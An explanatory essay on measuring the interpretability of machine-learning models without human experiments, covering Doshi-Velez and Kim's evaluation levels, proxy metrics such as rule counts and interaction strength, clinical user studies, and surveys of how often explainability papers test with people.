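# Functionally-grounded evaluation: measuring interpretability without human experiments

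## What does it mean to measure interpretability without people?

A machine-learning model is a program that finds patterns in past cases and uses them to make predictions about new ones. Some models are small enough to write on an index card. Others, especially large neural networks, use so many learned numbers that nobody can work out how they reached a prediction by reading those numbers. Interpretability usually means how well people can understand such a system, and anyone who claims that one method is more interpretable than another needs a way to measure it. The obvious way is to show the method to people and test what they understand. In functionally-grounded evaluation, the researcher instead picks a formal definition, such as the number of rules in a model, computes it without testing anyone, and treats the result as a sign of how well people would understand the model.

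Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) named this practice functionally-grounded evaluation in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They define interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...", which makes it difficult to measure without people. A score that involves no human can still be evidence about interpretability, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether the score rises and falls with human understanding.

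### Why people want interpretable models

Many systems, such as postal-code sorters, need no explanation because their mistakes have minor consequences or because long use has shown that they work. Doshi-Velez and Kim trace the need for interpretability to incompleteness, which means that the formal problem a system solves leaves out some of what people want from it. A lender may want fair decisions without being able to define fairness fully, and a clinical system may optimise cholesterol levels but ignore whether patients will stick to the treatment. An explanation can help people notice such omissions. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty because engineers can quantify the uncertainty in a missile's estimated position and reason with it, but they can't quantify a requirement that nobody has managed to write down.

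*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in which researchers trained models to estimate the probability that a patient with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. On one dataset, the neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum. (AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.) A less accurate system in the same project produced rules that people could read, including the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

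The pattern was real because doctors had been sending asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died less often than others. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to treat as an outpatient would have denied asthmatic patients the care that had lowered their death rate. This problem did not show up in accuracy scores because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients. The researchers reasoned that the neural networks must have learned the asthma pattern too, and perhaps other patterns that nobody could see, so they went ahead with logistic regression.

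The case for interpretability was easy to make, and many authors made it without settling what they meant by the word. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers declared their models interpretable without justifying the claim, while their motives and definitions differed and sometimes did not overlap. In *Why Interpretability*, a workshop talk of the same year, Doshi-Velez compared the demand for interpretability to asking for "good predictions", which is reasonable but can't be tested until someone chooses a measure of good. In the taxonomy they published in 2017, she and Kim tried to describe what a test of interpretability would look like.

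### Three levels of evaluation

Suppose the makers of a model that helps doctors diagnose pneumonia call it interpretable. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe three levels at which the makers could support that claim.

In application-grounded evaluation, doctors use the model and its explanations on cases, and the researcher measures whether they diagnose better. A shortened version of the task still counts if the participants are the experts the system was built for. A good baseline is how much explanations written by another person help doctors. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran such a study, and the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the main results. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge from written cases whether a patient's respiratory failure came from pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Unaided,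 the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. Their accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points with a reasonably accurate model, and by 4.4 points when the model also provided a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that mattered to its prediction.

Human-grounded evaluation keeps real people but simplifies the task, so that lay participants can do it. They are cheaper than doctors and far easier to find. One such task is forward simulation: a person sees an input and an explanation and has to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. (Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggest asking people which of two explanations is better, or asking what would have to change in the input for the model to give a different answer.)

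Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, ran what amounts to a forward-simulation test on a model that classifies chest X-rays as pneumonia or not. Only eight of their 118 participants reported any experience in health care. Each participant saw twelve X-rays with one of three kinds of explanation. Two were LIME and LRP, established methods that highlight important regions of an image. The third was a counterfactual, a slightly altered copy of the X-ray that the model would classify differently. People in a pilot had tended to project their own reasoning onto the model, so the researchers asked participants for their own diagnosis before asking them to predict the model's. The model was wrong on half of the chosen images, so a participant who diagnosed every X-ray correctly and assumed that the model did too would have scored six out of twelve. The counterfactual group predicted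 the model's decisions much better than either of the other groups, by about one and a half standard deviations.

That is a large effect. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes the experiment as the most rigorous it found, but notes that using non-expert participants limits what the experiment can show about clinical use.

Functionally-grounded evaluation measures interpretability without asking people to examine the explanations. If the pneumonia model is a list of if-then rules, its makers can count the rules with a short script and report the count. Mertes and colleagues also computed a score of this kind. Before recruiting anyone, they ran their altered X-rays back through the classifier and found that 94.68% of them changed its decision, compared with 37.75% for the standard image-translation method they had built on. This showed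 that the counterfactuals worked as intended on the model, but not whether a person could learn anything from them.

### What a proxy claim contains

A proxy is a quantity that somebody measures in place of the one that matters. The cholesterol level in the clinical example is a proxy for the patient's health, and the rule count is a proxy for whether doctors can understand and use the model.

Suppose a researcher reports that a new method is more interpretable than an old one because it diagnoses pneumonia with six rules instead of fifteen. This claim holds only if the researcher computed the score correctly and the score tracks something that people need. Anyone with the code can check the computation, including whether both methods ran on the same patients and whether a rule with four conditions counts as one rule or four. But more careful counting does not help determine whether doctors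 catch more of the model's mistakes with six rules than with fifteen, because that depends on the doctors.

Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledged this dependence. They thought functionally-grounded evaluation was most appropriate for kinds of model that human experiments had already validated. In one of their examples, a researcher shows that a method produces sparser models than its competitors, meaning models that use fewer features (the individual pieces of information about each case). They add that this assumes earlier human experiments have justified rewarding sparsity.

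Even a simple measure like model size can mislead. Lipton points out that the total size of a decision tree, which is a branching series of questions, may grow much faster than the length of any single path through it. A tree that asks every patient four yes-or-no questions can contain fifteen questions in total. A doctor checking one diagnosis has to follow four of them, while a hospital auditing the model has to read all fifteen. Both counts are correct, and which one tracks understanding depends on who is using the tree and why.

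Proxies also tend not to carry over from one kind of explanation to another. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how anyone would compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes, which are representative past cases. The X-ray experiment had a similar problem. The share of altered images that change the classifier's decision can score counterfactuals, but a heatmap contains no altered image to test, so the score cannot rank the two. Lay participants could compare them because the task of predicting the model's output is the same for both kinds of explanation.

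People ask for interpretability because formal objectives leave things out. A formal score for interpretability is also an objective, so it can have the same problem.

Researchers nonetheless rely on such scores far more than on people. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, examined 312 papers that introduced explanation methods at twelve leading computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these papers, 58% included some quantitative evaluation and 22% included a user study. Among those with user studies, 23% used domain experts, or about 5% of all the papers. A third of the papers offered only hand-picked examples that looked convincing.

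Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found human tests in 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. But they read only the 253 papers whose title or abstract contained a phrase such as "human experiment" or "user feedback". Their search terms did not include "user study", probably the most common name for such a test, so the 0.7% is best treated as a minimum. Their finding that nearly half of the relevant papers among those 253 had no human test is more informative. Some of those papers' authors argued that their model was explainable by design and so needed no human test.

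### Readable models and added explanations

A model is "explainable by design" if it is simple enough for a person to read, so that the model is its own explanation. If a model is opaque, someone has to explain it afterwards, usually with a second, simpler model or a picture. Lipton calls the first approach transparency and the second post-hoc interpretability.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly could replace it. Any explanation worth adding is therefore wrong somewhere, and the user cannot tell where. It can also reproduce most of the model's predictions and still misdescribe how the model works. In her example, models that predict re-arrest typically use age and criminal history but not race. Both inputs correlate with race in the data, so a second model could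 reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race, which the first model does not use. She concludes that high-stakes decisions call for readable models, and she disputes the common belief that these must be less accurate. Records of 14,199 pneumonia patients give her some support. A readable model that Caruana and colleagues built on them reached an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest, a standard opaque method.

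Lipton argues that even models from "readable" classes can be too large to understand. A list of thousands of rules is transparent in principle but too long to follow in practice, and he suggests that a compact neural network could be easier to understand than an unwieldy rule list or a very deep tree. If he is right, a model's class is little evidence that people can understand it, and somebody still has to establish how large a model can get before people lose track of it.

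Added explanations come in several forms, two of which matter most for what follows. A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. The readable pneumonia model shows what such numbers look like, because it is essentially a sum:

risk score = baseline + contribution of age + contribution of asthma + …

with a few extra terms for pairs of features. Age contributes about −0.25 for a patient under 50 and about +0.35 for one over 85, and anyone can read those values off a graph. An opaque model has no such terms, so an attribution method has to estimate them. LIME does it by fitting a small linear model to the opaque model's behaviour around a single case. Other methods calculate how much the output would shift if each pixel of an image changed slightly, and the resulting heatmap is a feature attribution with one number per pixel.

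A rationale is cruder than an attribution. It identifies a subset of the input as the basis of the prediction, such as a few words in a doctor's note or a patch of an X-ray, but gives no weights within that subset. Nauta and colleagues classify rationales under "localization". Mertes and colleagues in effect turned an attribution into a rationale when they showed participants the five image patches that LIME rated most important.

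Neither form shows what the model does with the parts it marks. Rudin gives two heatmaps for one photograph of a dog. They look almost the same, although one marks the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other marks the evidence for a transverse flute.

An explanation added to a model has to be faithful, meaning that it accurately represents what the model does, as well as easy for people to follow. Nauta and colleagues collect many warnings against judging faithfulness by eye, since an explanation may look reasonable and be false, or look strange because it accurately describes a bad model. Computed scores are easier to justify for faithfulness than for simplicity, because faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and a model, and a human audience has no special authority over it.

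Jabbour's study shows why faithfulness is still not enough. The researchers also built deliberately flawed models, including one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. The heatmaps faithfully exposed the flaw by highlighting irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density. The flawed models still lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the University of Michigan reports that the heatmaps did not help them recover.

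## When is it reasonable to leave people out?

Doshi-Velez and Kim name three situations in which a researcher can reasonably score interpretability without human experiments. They call functionally-grounded evaluation "most appropriate" once human experiments have validated the class of model or the regularizer, a penalty that steers training towards a property such as using few features. They say it "may also be appropriate" when a method is not yet mature or when experiments on people would be unethical. They give examples only for the first situation and barely argue for the other two.

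They also note that even a simple experiment with lay people takes time and money and needs approval from an ethics board, which may be more than a machine-learning researcher can manage. They give this as a reason functionally-grounded evaluation appeals to researchers, but don't include it among the conditions that make the method appropriate.

### Models that people have already tested

Suppose experiments have shown that doctors can follow and use lists of up to ten rules, and a researcher then invents a training method that finds more accurate ten-rule lists. She doesn't need to recruit more doctors, because they would be reading the same kind of list as before, and she can measure the gain in accuracy on stored cases. Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples include this sort of improvement, in which a class of model already proven interpretable makes better predictions.

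Their other example, a method that produces sparser models than its competitors, requires more evidence from the earlier experiments. To claim an advantage from sparsity, a researcher needs evidence that people do better as models get sparser, at least over the range in which the methods differ. An experiment in which people coped well with five features does not show that they would cope better with three. They might do worse if the two missing features were ones they wanted to check.

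It is also unclear how far a validation generalizes. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept experiments with lay people on simplified tasks, but they also imagine a table with a row for every real task and a column for every method. One cell would record how well a decision tree of depth less than four helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30 in the United States. That result might not hold for nurses or for 80-year-old patients. They hoped that researchers who filled in enough cells could find factors that tasks share, such as how long the user has to decide, and use them to predict which methods would suit a new task. Each cell needs an experiment in a real application, so the table would be expensive to fill. Without it, a researcher has to argue case by case that an earlier experiment is similar enough to the new setting.

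Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *Position*, which criticises explainability research for producing methods faster than ways of judging them. They want researchers to treat a property such as sparsity as a hypothesis and test with people whether it predicts performance on a specific task. A metric that passes can then act as a proxy for that task, but they regard it as a cheaper complement to human tests that cannot fully replace them.

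This standard is closer to what the argument requires, because a class of model can easily become known as interpretable without anyone having tested it. Doshi-Velez and Kim's example of a proxy is decision trees, which researchers "have considered" interpretable in many situations, a weaker claim than that people did well with them. Suh and colleagues found papers in which researchers skipped human tests because their method produced short or plain-language explanations, which they took to be obviously clear. These researchers treated a class of explanation as validated without evidence that it had been.

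### Methods that are not ready for people

A new explanation method may contain a bug that makes its output meaningless, and asking people to study that output wastes their time. Early user studies can also mislead the researcher. Nauta and colleagues cite Greenberg and Buxton's warning, made about software usability, that user studies early in design can quash creative ideas or promote poor ones. For example, a sound method with a clumsy display might do badly with users, and the researcher might abandon the method instead of fixing the display. Nauta and colleagues also cite Miller, a researcher on explanation, who concludes that proxy studies are especially valid early in development.

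People also miss some failures that a computer can find. The same review describes work by Adebayo and colleagues, who showed that heatmaps for image classifiers can look very similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines and has no access to the classifier. Someone who sees the outline of a dog light up may accept it as the reason the classifier answered "dog". A researcher can catch this mistake by scrambling the classifier's learned numbers and checking whether the heatmap changes.

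In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) ran a computed check of this kind before showing explanations to anyone. They tried to generate a counterfactual for each of 2,108 test cases about poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, and 991 of the attempts changed the model's prediction to the intended class. A counterfactual must change the prediction by definition, so the researchers could discard the other 1,117 without consulting anyone. The check did not measure whether the remaining 991 were useful to people. When participants rated a sample of these, the standard computed metrics tracked their ratings only weakly.

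A developer can safely reject a method because of its score only if the score measures a property the method must have. For example, a counterfactual must change the prediction. But a rule list doesn't have to be short, so a developer who discards every list of more than ten rules may discard the one that doctors would have found clearest.

Some researchers would leave people out of evaluation for longer. Nauta and colleagues report an argument by Herman and by Ancona and colleagues that user studies favour simple explanations close to what users expect, and so penalise methods that reflect the network more accurately. This is a good objection to asking people which explanation they prefer. It applies less to forward simulation, because participants who trust an explanation that fits their expectations but misdescribes the model will tend to predict the wrong outputs.

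A harder problem for the immaturity argument is that nobody has said when a method stops being immature. Every method is new in the paper that introduces it, and Moshkovitz and colleagues estimate that 77% of recent explainability papers at three leading machine-learning conferences propose a new one. If researchers can call each method immature and then move on to the next, they never test any of them with people.

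Moshkovitz and colleagues reject a related defence of the field, that deep learning also advanced by trial and error long before it had a theory. They argue that deep-learning researchers could see predictions getting better, whereas explainability researchers have no clear signal of progress. Similarly, a researcher who never measures an outcome in people can see a method's scores improve but can't tell whether it has become more useful. Immaturity is therefore a good reason to postpone a human study, as long as the researcher doesn't claim in the meantime that the method helps people.

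### Experiments that might do harm

Doshi-Velez and Kim don't say which experiments they would consider unethical, but the most obvious candidate is in medicine. A doctor who sees a convincing but misleading explanation may accept a wrong diagnosis, which could harm the patient. The argument is that researchers shouldn't show doctors explanations until there is reason to think they are sound, and that until then a computed score is the only evidence researchers can ethically collect.

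Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, studied this danger using written cases, so a wrong answer could not harm a patient. Each clinician diagnosed two cases without a model, to establish a baseline, and then six with a model's predictions. The predictions came from a standard model in three of the six cases and from a deliberately biased one in the other three. The researchers randomly assigned about half the clinicians to see heatmaps as well.

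The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference of about two points was not statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The heatmaps may have helped somewhat, but even a gain of 7.2 points would fall well short of the 11 or so needed to return clinicians to their baseline.

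This result weakens the ethical case for leaving people out. The heatmaps were faithful, so the harm came from how clinicians responded to them, and only a study with clinicians could have found it. If a hospital installs the system without such a study, its doctors and patients become the first test subjects, without having agreed to it and perhaps without anyone measuring the outcome. The risk of harm can justify withholding an explanation from study participants only while it is also being withheld from users because of that risk.

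Some studies deceive their participants. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which clinicians chose insulin doses for ten cases after seeing false explanations, and nobody told them the explanations were faulty. The researchers made the explanations by shuffling the features and their stated contributions, and experts then checked that none of the results matched a plausible but rare clinical situation. An ethics board would have to weigh that deception, and would presumably insist that no real dose depended on the answers. But the design tests whether doctors follow an explanation just because there is one, which matters for safety.

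A weakness of written cases is that clinicians have no patient waiting, and may check the model more or less carefully than they would on a ward. Somebody eventually has to try the system in real care, and medical researchers have a guideline, DECIDE-AI, for reporting the first attempts. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, a review of such frameworks, Vasey and colleagues developed it through a consensus process with 151 experts and 20 stakeholder groups. It focuses on clinical utility, safety, human factors (how people work with the system) and preparation for larger trials. Under its checklist, which *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces, researchers should state who the intended users are and how the system will fit into a patient's care.

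DECIDE-AI is a guideline for reporting studies, so following it does not make a dangerous study safe. It does show how medicine usually handles this kind of risk, which is to run a small, closely watched study before a large one. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, a review of AI in cancer treatment, takes this approach further by recommending that researchers start recording how clinicians review, override or act on a model's advice before the model has proved accurate.

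The ethical argument is stronger where taking part is harmful. Lay participants testing explanations of a model that detects images of child abuse would have to look at the images, and no redesign of the task fully removes that problem. Explanations that involve private medical records raise a milder version of it. But in both cases, researchers may be able to recruit people who already handle the material in their work, such as police investigators or the patients' own doctors.

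### What human studies cost

Testing lay people costs less than the complaints about it suggest. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, paid 200 participants £3.00 each, or £600 in total, to predict a simulated model's decisions from explanations of varying accuracy. Liedeker and colleagues paid £2.75 each, or about £459 for the 167 people whose ratings they analysed. Neither figure includes the recruitment platform's fees or the researchers' time, which may well have cost more. Baer and colleagues also had to design the task, get approval from their university's ethics board and register their hypotheses in advance, which takes real effort but is normal in any field that studies people.

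Nauta and colleagues also report a concern that the online platforms used for studies like these are largely unregulated and pay workers badly. Researchers control much of this. Liedeker and colleagues matched their rate to the German minimum wage, and the median participant in the other study finished in just over 12 minutes, earning more than £14 an hour.

A cheap study can be too small to give a clear answer. Liedeker and colleagues had between 25 and 30 explanations per dataset, enough to detect a strong correlation between a metric and people's ratings but often too few to detect a moderate one. With about 50 people in each group, Baer and colleagues could not determine whether participants did worse when explanations were 85% correct than when they were fully correct. Competing methods usually produce good explanations that differ only slightly, and small differences are the most expensive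 to test.

Experts are much harder to get. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans unaided, then with a model's predictions, and then with a heatmap as well. If every surgeon read every scan each time, that makes 2,625 readings. The predictions raised accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues needed clinicians from 13 American states and collected their data between April 2022 and January 2023. Among the 128 papers with human tests that Suh and colleagues found, a number relied on only two or three domain experts, and 13 did not say how many people took part.

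The number of explanations to be judged is a better reason than price for using a computed score. Qi and colleagues, quoted by Nauta and colleagues, note that small changes to a method's settings can generate thousands of different explanations, far faster than people can judge them. Liedeker and colleagues had 85 explanations rated, at about £5.40 per explanation. At that rate, a bank that explained a million lending decisions would pay about £5.4 million to have every explanation rated.

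A human study can test a sample of explanations rather than all of them. Liedeker and colleagues sorted their 991 valid counterfactuals into groups with similar computed scores and drew a sample of 85 from across the groups. A sample like this can show whether a method's explanations tend to satisfy people, but not whether the explanation given to a particular customer is good or which of a thousand settings a developer should choose. Only a computed score can be run that many times, and its results are worth acting on only if somebody has checked, on a sample, that the score tracks what people get from the explanations. The expense of human studies therefore makes a validated metric more valuable, since researchers can pay for the validation once and use the metric many times, but it doesn't make an unvalidated metric more trustworthy.

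### How often researchers test with people

Suh and colleagues report human tests in 0.7% of papers, while Nauta and colleagues report user studies in 22%. These figures look impossible to reconcile. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from recent editions of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three main machine-learning conferences. It classified 56% of the papers as claiming to test faithfulness and 11% as claiming a user study, which falls between the other two figures.

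Part of the gap comes from where the researchers looked for human tests. Suh and colleagues searched only titles and abstracts, so a paper that described its user study only in the main text was included in their total of 18,254 but not counted as tested. The two conference surveys covered the main text. Suh and colleagues argue that even if their search missed nine out of ten human tests, the true share would be only 7%, but both conference surveys found a higher share.

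The share of papers with user studies also depends on the conference. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked the same questions about smaller sets of 2025 papers from CVPR, a computer-vision conference, and ACL, a language-processing conference. The shares there were higher, at 19% and 20%, close to the 22% that Nauta and colleagues found at twelve conferences, including these two. Another difference is that the 22% covers only papers that introduce an explanation method, while the 617 papers include theory and analysis. Both surveys leave out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

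The 11% figure is rough. The researchers compared 25 of the language model's answers with their own and agreed with 22. That is about one check for each of the 20 questions, so they may hardly have tested whether the model could tell if a paper had a user study. The share it found was at least steady, between 9% and 11% at each of the six conference editions. Even if the 11% is somewhat off, computed tests outnumber human ones by a wide margin in the conference papers. Nauta and colleagues also found that the share of papers with user studies stayed at around 20% a year while the share with quantitative tests rose slowly.

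People who use explanation methods in their own projects rarely test them on others either. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. Four had run a user study to check whether their explanations were correct, and five had assumed they were because the explanations matched what they expected.

None of these surveys shows how many papers left people out without a good reason. A researcher who claims only that an explanation is faithful may not need a user study, so the 89% of papers without one include some that didn't need one. The 109 papers that turned up in Suh and colleagues' search for human tests but contained none are harder to defend. In some, the researchers had only compared the output with existing human labels or trained the model on human data, neither of which shows that anyone understood the explanation.

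### Matching the claim to the evidence

Whether a missing user study is a fault depends on what the researcher claims. Doshi-Velez and Kim start from a rule that they think already holds in machine learning generally, that "the evaluation should match the claimed contribution". Someone who builds a game-playing program should show that it wins games, perhaps against a human. Someone who proposes a general method should show that it works on a range of benchmarks. For explanations, the rule gives results like these:

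| Claim | Evidence that matches it |
|---|---|
| The method finds shorter rule lists with the same accuracy | A count of the rules and a measurement of accuracy |
| The heatmap shows which pixels the model relied on | A computed test of faithfulness |
| People can tell from the explanation what the model will do | Forward simulation with people similar to the intended users |
| The explanation helps doctors notice the model's mistakes | Doctors judging cases, some of which the model gets wrong |

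A researcher can support the claims about length and pixels without recruiting anyone. Moshkovitz and colleagues allow for this, saying that they mainly criticize methods that claim to be useful to somebody, not studies of model internals done mainly for scientific understanding. In their checklist, they ask papers that do claim to be useful to include an evaluation with people in the intended setting or, when that is impossible, a computed metric validated for the task.

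Researchers who measure only the number of rules in a list can't conclude that a shorter list is more interpretable, because under Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition that is a claim about people. Suh and colleagues compare an untested explanation to a signal that nobody has confirmed receiving. To support the claim, researchers can cite an experiment in which shorter lists helped people like the intended users, or run one themselves. If they can do neither, they can still publish the rule count and describe the lists as shorter.

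The rule also applies to the choice of cases. If Jabbour and colleagues had tested only their standard model, they would have found that clinicians with heatmaps scored 4.4 points above their baseline. A hospital could have concluded from this that heatmaps make the system safe to use, even though no clinician in the study would have faced a biased model.

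## How can simplicity be turned into a number?

To score a model's simplicity, a researcher has to decide what to measure. Most researchers count the parts of the written model, such as its weights, branches or rules, so a list of six rules counts as simpler than a list of fifteen. Others count the steps it takes to run the model, describe the shape of the function it computes, or measure how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about it. These measures can rank the same two models in opposite orders, and researchers have tested only some of them on people.

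### Counting the parts

A linear model multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds up the results. Researchers usually measure its size by counting the nonzero weights, because a feature with a weight of zero has no effect on the prediction. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022), an overview of ways to train models towards several goals at once, describes the number of features as a popular and often suitable proxy for interpretability. Researchers also measure sparsity in counterfactuals, by counting the features that change, and in language models, by counting the internal features active at one time.

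A decision tree's depth is the largest number of tests on any path from the first test to an answer, and its leaves are the points where paths end. A full tree of yes-or-no tests with depth d has 2^d − 1 tests and 2^d leaves, so one of depth 4 has 15 tests and 16 leaves.

Measuring the simplicity of a rule-based model takes two numbers, the number of rules and their length, which usually means the number of conditions in each. A single count can mislead because the same model can be written in different ways. For example, the tree of depth 4 can be rewritten as 16 rules, one for each leaf, with four conditions each. The rules make the same predictions as the tree but contain 64 conditions.

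Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019) point out in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability* that many such measures can only be used to compare models of the same class. For example, we can compare the depths of two decision trees, but not a tree's depth with the number of non-zero weights in a linear model.

### Total size and work per input

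Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, propose a measure that applies across model classes. They count the operations a computer performs when it runs the model on one input, and use that count to estimate the work a person would do to run it by hand.

Work per input can rank models differently from total size. Suppose a hospital is choosing between a full tree of depth 4 and a linear classifier with six weights and an intercept (a constant added to the sum). The linear classifier is smaller, with seven parameters compared with the tree's 15 tests. But the tree takes less work per input, because a doctor answers only four questions for each patient. With the linear classifier, she does six multiplications and six additions and then compares the total with a threshold, which makes 13 operations.

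The result also depends on what counts as an operation. Slack and colleagues count reading a value from memory as one operation and checking whether the program has reached a leaf as another. Their rule gives three operations per test plus two at the end, so a path with five tests takes 17 and a path with ten takes 32. The four-test path would take 14, one more than the linear model's 13, but the 13 leaves out memory reads. When those are counted too, as the rule requires, the tree again takes fewer operations.

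A doctor would not notice most of these operations. Apart from the bookkeeping, the measure used by Slack and colleagues also counts checking whether a patient is over 65 as one step, the same as multiplying −218 by 0.2 (a calculation from their study), though a doctor would notice the difference.

### Cognitive chunks

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest counting in units that match how people think. They call the basic units of an explanation cognitive chunks, which might be raw features, features derived from them (such as "neurological disorder" for a group of diseases) or prototypes. The term comes from research on memory. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) illustrate the idea with the letters CIAFBINSA, which are hard to remember until the reader sees the names of three American agencies in them.

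The number of chunks therefore depends on the reader. A clinician who already thinks of autism and ADHD as developmental diseases may take in a rule about developmental diseases as one idea, while someone without that concept has to learn the list.

This is why it is hard to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes. Suppose one model uses five features and another compares each new patient with three past patients, each described by 20 measurements. The second model has three chunks if a doctor takes in each past patient as a whole, and 60 if she has to read every measurement. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that a prototype can contain far more information than a feature, and ask whether people can handle similar numbers of each. They suggest testing whether interpretability depends on the form, number and organisation of the chunks, and on whether the chunks combine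 in simple ways.

*Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2019) proposes a score based on this idea. According to the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021), the score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the number of chunks in the input and output and on how much they interact. It involves no tests on people and assumes that fewer features mean greater explainability.

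### Measuring the function a model computes

Molnar and colleagues ignore how a model is written and measure how its predictions behave. Their method works on any model that accepts inputs and returns predictions, including one that a company offers only through an online service. It splits the model's function into three parts:

prediction = average prediction + main effects of single features + interactions

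A feature's main effect is a curve showing how the prediction changes, on average, as that feature changes. To estimate it, the researchers measure how much small changes in the feature move the prediction at each point in its range, then add up these changes along the range. Whatever the features' curves can't account for counts as interaction. For instance, if asthma changed the predicted risk only for patients over 65, no pair of separate curves for asthma and age could reproduce the model exactly.

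They then compute three numbers.

- **Features used.** The program takes a sample of cases and replaces one feature's value in each with a value from another case. If any prediction changes, the model uses that feature. In a check on decision trees, this count was off by 0.28 features on average with samples of 10 cases and exactly right with samples of 500.
- **Interaction strength.** This is the squared error of the main effects as a copy of the model, divided by the squared error of simply guessing the average prediction every time. A score of 0 means that the main effects reproduce the model perfectly.
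- **Main-effect complexity.** The program approximates each curve with straight segments until they explain 95% of its variation, and counts the coefficients it needed. It then averages the counts, giving more weight to features with larger effects. A straight line scores 1.

Because the scores apply to every kind of model, a researcher can measure how much accuracy is lost by choosing a simpler one. Molnar and colleagues searched for models that predict the quality of white wines on a scale from 0 to 10, and found 27 with different trade-offs between accuracy and simplicity. The most accurate used all 11 features, had an interaction strength of 0.64, and was wrong by 0.41 points on average. A model with straight-line effects and no interactions was wrong by 0.58 points, and a tree that used only four features was wrong by 0.59.

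The scores can also make a simple model look complex. On a dataset about superconductors, a tree of depth 2, which has at most three tests, had an interaction strength of 0.22, compared with 0.25 for a random forest that used all 81 features. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that short trees can get high scores, because the measures ignore a model's structure.

People often explain an opaque model by plotting its average response to each feature, but when features interact strongly, that average can be wrong about individual cases. A high interaction strength is meant to show that such plots will mislead. They would mislead for the three-test tree too, but people can understand three tests without a plot. Molnar and colleagues argue that low scores make explanations more compact and reliable, but they did not test whether people understand low-scoring models better.

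*Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) keeps the number of features but replaces the other two scores with the number of pairs of features that interact and the number of features whose effect is not monotone. A feature's effect is not monotone if raising the feature sometimes raises the prediction and sometimes lowers it. These counts are easier to explain to a client than a ratio of squared errors, but a pair that barely interacts counts as much as one that dominates the model.

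### Comparing model classes by computational difficulty

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares whole classes of models. It calls one class more interpretable than another, for a given question, if the question is fundamentally easier for a computer to answer about models in the first class. The paper studies models with only yes-or-no inputs and outputs, and asks questions that correspond to familiar kinds of explanation. The smallest change to the input that flips the output is a counterfactual, and the smallest set of features that guarantees the output is a kind of rationale.

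| Question about one input | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features flip the output? | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
| Do some k features guarantee the output, whatever the others are? | NP-complete | Easy | Harder than NP-complete |
| Does this particular set of features guarantee it? | Easy | Easy | coNP-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give "yes"? | Easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

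"Easy" means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Nobody knows a method that fast for any of the other entries, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. (NP-complete and coNP-complete problems have yes-or-no answers, and #P-complete problems ask for a count.)

To flip a linear model's output, a program can rank the features by how strongly they support the current answer and change the strongest ones first. If changing the top three doesn't work, no other three will. Counting is harder in a linear model because the program has to work out how many combinations of weights reach the threshold, and there may be no shortcut. Counting is easier in a tree, where the program can start at the leaves and add up the counts branch by branch.

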